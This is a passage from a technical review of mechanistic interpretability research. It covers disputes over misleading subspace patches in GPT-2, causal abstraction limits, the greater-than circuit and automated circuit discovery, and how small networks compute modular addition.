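In the MLP layer, patching one direction had a large effect, although replacing the entire layer's activity slightly helped the right answer. Most of the effect vanished when the team removed the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there the team removed the part that the name movers do not read, and the direction kept nearly all its effect. The stream direction also closely matched one computed separately, using what the name movers respond to.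 Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the S-inhibition heads wrote a signal to it that depended on the order of the names.

Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not used in the search. The restriction to one direction does not explain it either, because with 100 directions the effect in the MLP layer rose to 62 per cent but fell to 17 per cent when the team separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

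The most telling control used an MLP layer with random weights. The team searched this layer's neurons for a direction, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching along the trained layer's direction had. The random layer had learned nothing about names, so finding a direction that works in an MLP layer is not evidence that the layer has learned anything about them.

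### Changing facts

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, the team searched an MLP layer for a direction that would make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt, and they often found one. The effect disappeared when the team removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

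This result bears on an older puzzle about fact editing. Kevin Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the early-middle MLP layers and devised a way to overwrite a fact with a small change to one layer's output weights. Peter Hase and colleagues then found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one MLP direction, there is a weight edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that word. They also found that an intervention on one direction closely imitates the published edits in layers 20 to 35, and that it almost completely fails without its disconnected part. A successful edit can therefore create a new pathway, so its success does not show where the model stored the fact.

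The paper recommends searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch. For a direction inside an MLP layer, it suggests removing the disconnected part and patching again, and checking whether real prompts differ mainly along that part. It also advises tracing which components write to the direction and which read it, since a change in the output is not enough evidence on its own.

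### The reply

Wu and colleagues argue that the test with the disconnected part removed would also reject sound explanations. Their example is the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues believe genuinely carries the signal. Only the part of a direction along the output weights (0, 2, 1) can affect the output. For the third unit, (0, 0, 1), that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along it from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains.

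This figure depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling the vector removes the loss: the patch then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, which mentions that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such vectors but predicts that rescaling would make the loss larger. However, the misleading diagonal also passes after rescaling, so the test still cannot distinguish between directions in this network. With a single output, every direction that affects the output has its effective part along the same line. The small network is too simple to show whether the test works. A real MLP layer writes 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

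The reply also argues, independently of this calculation, that even a genuine direction may have a disconnected part, because a layer's activity naturally varies in ways that do not affect later layers. This is true, so having such a part should not disqualify a direction. However, Makelov and colleagues present evidence that the effect in the MLP layer largely depends on the disconnected part, while the effect in the residual stream does not.

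Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4 per cent a failure, compared with about 85 per cent in their own work on another model. A patch that moved the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing any answer. The objection is fair in principle, but GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.3 on these prompts, which makes the right name about 27 times as probable as the wrong one, so halving the difference is a real change.

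When they searched each head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0 per cent on interchange accuracy, including the two S-inhibition heads, 6 and 10. But accuracy fell most when they left either of these two out of a search over all the heads. Interchange accuracy can therefore miss a component that contributes to a signal but cannot reverse the answer alone, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference.

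The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it probably would not work on others. Wu and colleagues would not accept a direction found this way as an explanation, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about careful use of the method, but it still shows that a patch can change the fact a model recalls without revealing where the model stores it.

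### Facts and definitions

The two teams agree almost completely about what happens in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues reran the search for the position signal and got an interchange accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer, close to the original figures. They also agree that misleading directions like the one found in the MLP layer "will be common", although they call the evidence from real models weak.

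Whether such a direction is an illusion depends on definitions. Both papers show that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the diagonal the unit that carries the signal, and the original third unit loses its special status. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in that network. They reject a similar rotation in GPT-2 small because it would have to mix MLP neurons with activity from other components, and attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs. That assumption is reasonable, but the patching experiment does not test it. They also concede that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define, and that the MLP layer might contain two position signals that cancel out. They think such cancellation is unlikely to be common, partly because the search also succeeds with random weights.

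In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) blamed "naïve approaches" to subspace patching and added that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote this version. He also led the development of distributed alignment search and co-wrote the reply.

A circuit claim should explain how the model produces its behaviour on real prompts. The direction in the MLP layer is not part of that explanation, whatever it is called. The claim about the position direction in the residual stream has held up. More generally, inferring a variable's location from a successful patch requires other supporting evidence.

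### Causal abstraction without limits on the mapping

These searches are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which counts an algorithm as a description of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects under some mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear mappings, but the definition does not require the mapping to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when this restriction is removed.

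They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Some activity in each layer can produce any given output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

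Roughly, the activity still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and select activity that produces it. The mapping then performs the computation credited to the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models and an algorithm for identifying indirect objects, whose one internal variable is the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights. Linear mappings were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

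The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In a simpler task, interchange accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for one of three algorithms, even with the flexible mappings. Still, high interchange accuracy means little unless the researcher also limits the mapping and justifies the limit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose that limit, since some models may store variables non-linearly.

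### Later work on misleading patches

Recent papers separate two questions that the original dispute conflated: whether a network and an algorithm agree under corresponding interventions, and where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under every such intervention does not answer the second question. A claim about location also requires dividing the network into parts and assigning each variable to its own part.

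Others try to keep patched activity close to what real prompts produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats movement along a dormant direction as one form of departure from normal activity, and trains mappings that limit such departures where they affect behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this reduces departures in general without singling out the harmful ones. It modifies real models by adding pathways that do nothing on the benchmark prompts, so researchers know which patches succeed for the wrong reason, and then scores methods on how well they detect those patches. This avoids having to define the true explanation, at least for the planted pathways.

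A search restricted to linear mappings can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear mappings combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. A more flexible kind of linear mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even when a mapping produces such an imitation, the model may still store the real variable in a form that linear mappings miss.

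## Greater-than: a circuit found again and found too large

The disputed direction lay in an MLP layer that contributes little to choosing a name. In another well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, MLP layers perform the main computation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply the next two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense.

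They generated prompts from 120 nouns and start years ending in 02 to 98, and scored the model by its probability difference:

probability difference = Σ_(y > YY) p(y) − Σ_(y ≤ YY) p(y)

Here YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the end year y. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the team checked that the probabilities jump at the start year. On average, the year just after the start year was 6 percentage points more probable than the year just before it.

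### From the start year to the end year

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching with prompts whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, including many wrong ones. They worked back from the output and identified the last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9.

The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the final position. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years. Layer 11 does much the same, but only for roughly the next 50 years, which may reflect how long wars and dynasties tend to last. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through these three layers. Patching its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14 per cent, while patching its routes through the later layers reduced it by 39 per cent.

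When everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts, the probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the full model's. When the circuit received them instead, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* later measured a fully ablated model at −46 per cent on similar prompts. After correcting for that baseline, the circuit keeps about 93 per cent of the effect, and the rest of the model about 7 per cent.

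It is less clear how the MLP layers make the comparison. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together produce a rough version of it, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one, but no single neuron does it alone. The model's internal activity also arranges the years in numerical order, which could have been the basis of the comparison, but removing the directions that carry this order changed little. The model still scored 64.7 per cent after Hanna and colleagues erased everything a linear method could extract about the start year from the heads' output. They left open the possibility that the MLP layers use a memorized table of which years follow which.

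### The same circuit on other prompts

The team also ran the circuit, unchanged, on three other kinds of prompt that call for a larger number:

| Prompt | Share of the model's performance kept |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that ring ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

Adding MLP layer 7 and two more heads raised the last figure to 90.3 per cent.

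The model's mistakes are better evidence of what the circuit does. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should choose a number smaller than YY, but it chooses a larger one, and the same circuit accounts for over 90 per cent of this behaviour. Both the successes and this error can be explained if the circuit raises the probability of later years whenever a prompt looks like a range. But the circuit is not a general tool for comparing numbers. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model repeats YY, using a different set of heads and MLP layers.

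### Finding the circuit by program

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the slow part of this work with a program called ACDC. The program works backward through the model from the output. At each component, it replaces the value of each incoming edge, one at a time, with that edge's value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much worse the result is on a chosen metric. If the result worsens by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

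On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in that circuit, so 68 edges drawn at random from the whole model would include fewer than one of them on average. The match is clearly not luck, although the run missed about three-quarters of the published edges.

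ACDC's agreement with the hand-found circuit is still weaker support for the circuit than it appears, because the experiment was designed to test ACDC. It treated the hand-found circuit as the correct answer and scored ACDC on how well it matched. Citing the agreement as confirmation of the circuit therefore assumes that ACDC works, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Both searches also used the year-span prompts, the 01 prompts, the probability difference and patching, and both projects came out of the same Redwood Research programme. If the 01 prompts hid an important component, both searches would probably miss it. The agreement does make it unlikely that the original team overlooked a result or let intuition decide which parts to keep.

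Making the answer key required some judgement. The 2023 paper drew its circuit as groups of components, and Conmy and colleagues turned the drawing into a list of edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next. Edges into the heads' queries would have made up more than half of the list, so they kept only the query edges that came from early MLP layers. They warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

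ACDC's success also depended on its settings. The team summarized its performance over many thresholds with a score that is 1 for perfect separation of the circuit's edges from the others and about 0.5 for guessing. On greater-than, ACDC scored 0.853 when it was set to match the model's output probabilities, but 0.461 when it used the probability difference, the metric used in the 68-edge run. A single threshold can work well even when the overall score is poor, but a researcher studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to help choose it.

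### Most of the right parts, half the behaviour

Many later search methods also used agreement with hand-found circuits as their measure of success. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested what that agreement is worth. It examined edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of patching an edge from the slope of the loss:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are component u's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the slope of the loss L with respect to the input of component v. The smallest circuit from this method that contained at least 90 per cent of the hand-found components was only 51 per cent faithful for greater-than and 0 per cent faithful for indirect objects.

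A single missing edge can cause this. In a test on verb agreement, the faster method omitted the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and the circuit failed without it. The method can miss such an edge because the slope may be near zero at the normal prompt even though a large change in the edge's value would matter. Averaging slopes at several points between the corrupted and normal prompts helps, and on greater-than it raised the faithfulness of small circuits by about 0.1.

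The same paper supports the original claim better than ACDC's agreement does. It searched for separate circuits for year spans, prices and number sequences, then ran each circuit on the other two tasks. All three transferred well, which is direct evidence that GPT-2 small handles these prompts in much the same way. The check is not fully independent, since Michael Hanna led both studies, but the search method was new. The original claim about which kinds of component perform the task has held.

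### Three strict tests

None of this shows whether the circuit contains everything it needs and nothing else. Shi and colleagues turned those requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from models compiled from known programs, one that computes the proportion of x's in a list and one that reverses a list. The other four were the circuits for greater-than, indirect objects, Python documentation (docstring) and repeated text (induction).

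The **equivalence** test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the model. If it does, the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts. The test accepted anything from 40 to 60 per cent.

The **independence** test checks whether removing the circuit removes the ability. It compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's scores across prompts. If the two still vary together, something outside the circuit supposedly still carries relevant information.

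The **minimality** test checks whether every edge in the circuit matters. To decide which effects are negligible, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in score. They repeated this at least 1,000 times for each circuit. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the test shows that removing it does not reliably have a larger effect than 90 per cent of these random removals.

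| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Same output | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| List reversal (compiled) | Same output | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

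The compiled circuits act as a control because they are known to be correct, so any useful test must accept them. But they make the equivalence test easy to pass, since their output is identical to the model's by construction and neither can outperform the other. They also do not show how well the tests detect a circuit that is slightly wrong. The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful, because the paper reports in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

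Failing these tests does not necessarily discredit a circuit. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored 1 per cent below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

The independence test may be unfair to the greater-than circuit in particular. Suppose that the rest of the model has no information about the start year and always gives the same distribution of end years. More of those end years will be correct when the start year is 1710 than when it is 1790, so its score will still depend on the start year. If the full model's score also depends on the start year, the two scores will be related and the circuit will fail the test, even though it carries all the information about the start year.

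This minimality test removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, unlike Wang and colleagues' version, which the indirect-object heads passed. Edges to and from backup heads can therefore look unnecessary.

### Better than random, and too large

Two looser tests compare each published circuit with random ones, which Shi and colleagues built by adding random paths from input to output until they reached a given size. The first measures whether the published circuit matches the model's performance more closely than the random ones do. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30 per cent.

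In the second test, a published circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from outside the published circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. For greater-than and indirect objects, removing the entire model appeared to do less damage than removing the circuit, which casts doubt on this measure. This no longer happened when the team replaced activity with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

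The most informative experiment removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. Removing about 50 per cent of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about 20 per cent from the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on how well each matched the model. Because the removed edges were all absent at once, the greater-than result cannot be explained by those edges backing one another up. This weakens the claim that the circuit is a minimal account of the behaviour.

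It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from the original paper. Shi and colleagues tested a 262-edge list that Conmy and colleagues had made by joining every member of one group to every member of the next, which probably added edges that do nothing. But the original circuit also linked all four late MLP layers to one another, so some of the excess may have been there from the start. ACDC's 68-edge result also suggests that a much smaller set of edges accounts for most of the behavior.

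Shi and colleagues describe several limits of their tests. The strict tests are very demanding, and the results of the looser ones depend on how one measures a circuit's size and chooses the random circuits. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant problem, but the team did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. They also kept each circuit's original experimental setup, although a different setup can change the result.

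### Few re-tests since 2024

Researchers have re-tested the greater-than circuit less often than induction heads or the indirect-object circuit. Recent papers mostly use the task to benchmark search methods, as *EAP-GP* (2025) did, or to measure how much search results vary, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) did in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Such work can show that small, faithful circuits exist, but it need not test what the heads and MLP layers do.

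*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treated the same edge at different positions in the sentence as separate edges. Its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than those from a search that ignored position, and were about as faithful. A circuit that includes each edge at every position therefore probably contains many edges that the task does not need.

It is also unclear whether one mechanism handles all the prompts. Rai and colleagues did not include greater-than among their four tasks, but they showed that a high score does not rule out several mechanisms. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit using an even mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found for each task separately scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on the other task, so the combined circuit had evidently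 merged two mechanisms. A faithful greater-than circuit could similarly combine, say, different mechanisms for early and late start years.

*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) looked for the circuit in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, and reports that it retained 87.7 per cent of greater-than circuit performance. But the study describes a different circuit from the original. It places the heads that encode the year in the first two layers and assigns the comparison to attention head 9.1, whereas Hanna and colleagues found that MLP layers 8 to 11 make the comparison. DistilGPT-2 doesn't have those layers, so it must compare the years somewhere else. To find out whether it uses the same method, researchers would have to trace its circuit from scratch, including the MLP layers.

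## Modular addition: one algorithm, two, or one family

Hanna and colleagues could not say how the MLP layers of GPT-2 small compare two years. Researchers have got further with arithmetic in much smaller networks, which are trained on a single task and can be examined almost weight by weight. The standard task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 4 is 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported that they had fully worked out the algorithm in one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Because they stated it as a formula, others could look for networks that depart from it, and soon found some.

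### Addition as rotation

The network takes "a b =" as input, with a and b between 0 and 112, and outputs their sum modulo 113. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorized those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

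According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles:

1. The embedding, the table that gives each number its vector, places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The network uses several circles at once.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
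3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is right.
4. The scores from all the circles add up to the logit of c.

With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two circles rules it out.

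### The evidence from one network

The embedding contains waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The combined weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies. Ten directions, two for each frequency, reproduce those weights with less than 0.55 per cent error.

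The neurons' activity also fits step 2. The sines and cosines of w(a+b) in that step explain 93 to 98 per cent of the activity's variance along the ten directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 follow mainly one frequency each. A weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies, with one fitted weight per frequency, explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues then ablated frequencies instead of heads. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other did not raise it. Keeping only the five lowered the already tiny loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

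These results leave little doubt that the network uses these five frequencies. The evidence about how it multiplies sines and cosines in step 2 is less complete. An attention head can multiply because its attention weight and the value it scales both depend on the input. Two of the four heads do this, but only for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two only amplify the existing waves. The MLP layer must therefore produce the remaining products, and the paper does not explain how its simple units do this.

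Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, passed the same checks, each using three or four frequencies. The team also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data. They concluded that every model that was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and generalized used some variation of the algorithm.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the clock algorithm and described an alternative. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one, they fixed the attention to always weight both inputs equally, which stops the heads from multiplying. That network still learned to add perfectly.

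It uses what they call the pizza algorithm, which also begins by placing the numbers on circles. Instead of adding the angles, it averages the two points. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. A midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, and the network has to treat both sides alike. That takes an absolute value, which is easy for neurons of the type used here. They are ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 for negative ones, and two of them together give |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values can also turn the half-angle back into the full one, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The score for answer c comes out as

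|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are and weakens the signal for some pairs. The second factor is the clock's score.

In addition modulo 13, with w = 2π/13, both 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 equal 8. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is the point 4, which is on the circle, so the factor is 1. The points 1 and 7 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint lies in the same direction but close to the centre, and the factor is only about 0.12. The correct answer's margin over the nearest wrong answer shrinks in proportion, from 0.11 to 0.014. The sum 9 + 12 is also 8 modulo 13, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from the point 4.

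| Frequency | 4 + 4 | 1 + 7 | 9 + 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (w = 2π/13) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Doubling the frequency strengthens the signal for 1 + 7 but weakens it for 9 + 12, so a pizza network needs several frequencies to cover all the pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that the main circles in their network had companion circles, where numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circles become neighbours. At the end of training, removing the companions while keeping the rest of the embedding lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent.

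### Telling a clock from a pizza

Much of the original evidence would look the same in either case, since a pizza network also has circles and a few key frequencies. Zhong and colleagues therefore devised two tests where the formulas give different predictions.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two input vectors. A pizza network uses only the sum of the inputs, so the two gradients should be identical, which gives a score of 1. A clock network multiplies the inputs together, so the gradients generally differ.

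Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b:

q = (average spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (its spread over all pairs)

Spread here means standard deviation. In an ideal pizza network with one circle, pairs with the same difference have the same logit, so q is 0. If the difference has no influence, q is close to 1.

| | Standard attention | Fixed, equal attention |
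|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with everything but the three largest circles removed from the embedding | 100% | 91.4% |
| Algorithm | Clock | Pizza |

The strongest evidence came from keeping one circle and discarding the rest of the embedding. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network with standard attention did not show this dependence on a − b, but its logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues attributed this variation to imperfect scoring in the last step.

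The formulas also provide a check on the original network. Because the clock formula lacks the distance factor, it can explain at most 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variance in a perfect pizza network's logits. It explained 95 per cent in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, so that network is probably close to a true clock. In their other models trained with weight decay, the figure ranged from 64 to 99 per cent. A low figure doesn't prove that a model uses the pizza algorithm, but it does weaken support for the claim that all of the models used the same algorithm.

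### Which networks learn which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly standard attention became clocks and networks with mostly fixed attention became pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more standard attention to become clocks. After several attempts, the researchers even got a pizza with fully standard attention, in a network eight times as wide as the original. Some networks may contain both clock circles and pizza circles.

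The two named algorithms describe only a minority of the transformers in these experiments, at least at the level of the embedding. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular only if its main components were almost perfect waves. By that standard, 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task were circular, as were between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left for later study.

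*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports another exception. Ootani fine-tuned an 11,856-parameter language model on arithmetic modulo 10 or less. Runs that generalized had periodic outputs, but the model did not place the digits on a clean circle. The right answers are periodic too, so periodic outputs are weak evidence about the mechanism. The study also shows that evidence from a single network can be unreliable. Changing only the number of processor threads altered whether the model generalized in 49 of 300 paired runs, with no detectable effect on the overall rate. Repeated runs also overturned three conclusions that Ootani had drawn from single runs.

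### The MLP layer as numerical integration

Absolute values explain how a pizza network could recover the sum, but a real MLP layer has many neurons whose weights do not follow that simple pattern. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do together by treating the layer as an approximation to one with infinitely many neurons, whose combined output is an integral.

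Suppose that a neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in direction φ. With r = cos(w(a−b)/2), its output is ReLU(r cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ)). Let its weight to answer c be cos(2φ − wc). If there were one neuron for every direction, their total contribution would be

∫ ReLU(r cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ)) · cos(2φ − wc) dφ = (2/3) |r| cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the pizza formula, up to a constant. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, and each supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. The approximation improves quickly. With evenly spaced directions, eight neurons would come within about 18 per cent of the integral's peak value, and 44 within 1 per cent. Forty-four is the number that Zhong and colleagues counted for one circle of a pizza network whose weights they examined in detail.

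This account explains why the neurons need to differ and how their errors cancel, which a list of neurons with matching frequencies does not. Yip and colleagues wanted an explanation compact enough to support a proof about the layer's behaviour. The account applies to transformers that use the pizza algorithm, so it does not settle how the original clock network computes its missing products.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same arrangement in a network with no attention, trained to add modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons had one frequency, and the angle of its output wave was twice that of its input wave, as in the weight cos(2φ − wc). The angles were spread evenly around the circle. When He and colleagues replaced the trained network's ReLU with the absolute value or the square, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With a linear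 function, it fell to 4.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. The absolute value and the square both give the same output for x and −x, as the pizza algorithm requires.

Squaring makes the mathematics easier, and it shows what becomes of the distance factor. The factor is now cos²(w(a−b)/2), and each frequency contributes

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

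Summed over all frequencies, the first term peaks at the right answer, and the other two peak at 2a and 2b, half as high. For 1 + 7 modulo 13, the network would favour 8 but would also raise the logits of 2 and 1. Extra frequencies ensure that the right answer has the highest logit by a large enough margin, but they do not completely remove the pizza algorithm's weakness.

### One scheme behind both

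McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one scheme. The scheme is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number modulo 15, for example, is fixed by its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. The sum of 7 and 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, and the only number from 0 to 14 that satisfies both is 4, so 4 is the answer modulo 15. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the cosets have only one number in common.

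A prime such as 13 has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. For example, a neuron whose weights follow cos(2π·5x/13) responds most to 0, then to 5 and 8, then to 3 and 10. Counting in steps of 8 modulo 13 places these numbers side by side in the sequence 2, 10, 5, 0, 8, 3, 11. The cosine is positive on exactly these seven numbers, which form an approximate coset. Neurons with the same frequency but different angles pick out different stretches of the same sequence, and neurons with another frequency use another step size. Each neuron raises the scores of one group of possible answers, and the right answer receives the highest total.

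The team trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, using Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza architectures for the transformers. Once the team corrected for frequency, first-layer neurons from all three kinds of network looked alike. Replacing them with fitted sine waves left accuracy unchanged across a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformer layers, the fits also needed waves in a + b.

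The scheme makes predictions of its own. One is that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If m frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, four frequencies give the correct answer at least an even chance of leading by a tenth of the maximum score. Doubling n increases the number of frequencies required by only slightly more than 0.5. As predicted, the number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, for both prime and composite moduli. Networks are also predicted to prefer exact cosets where these exist, and for addition modulo 66 they favoured frequencies that divide 66.

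The frequency result is less specific to the scheme than it seems. The calculation assumes that the logits are sums of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula with equal weights, and it omits the pizza's distance factor. It also does not explain why one-layer MLPs are an exception when they receive the numbers directly, without a trained embedding. These networks learn nearly every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. The preference for exact cosets is better evidence, since neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula predicts it.

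The team conjectures that the scheme extends to other mathematical groups, but their experiments cover only modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already tried to extend the rotation account to other groups.

### What networks learn before they generalize

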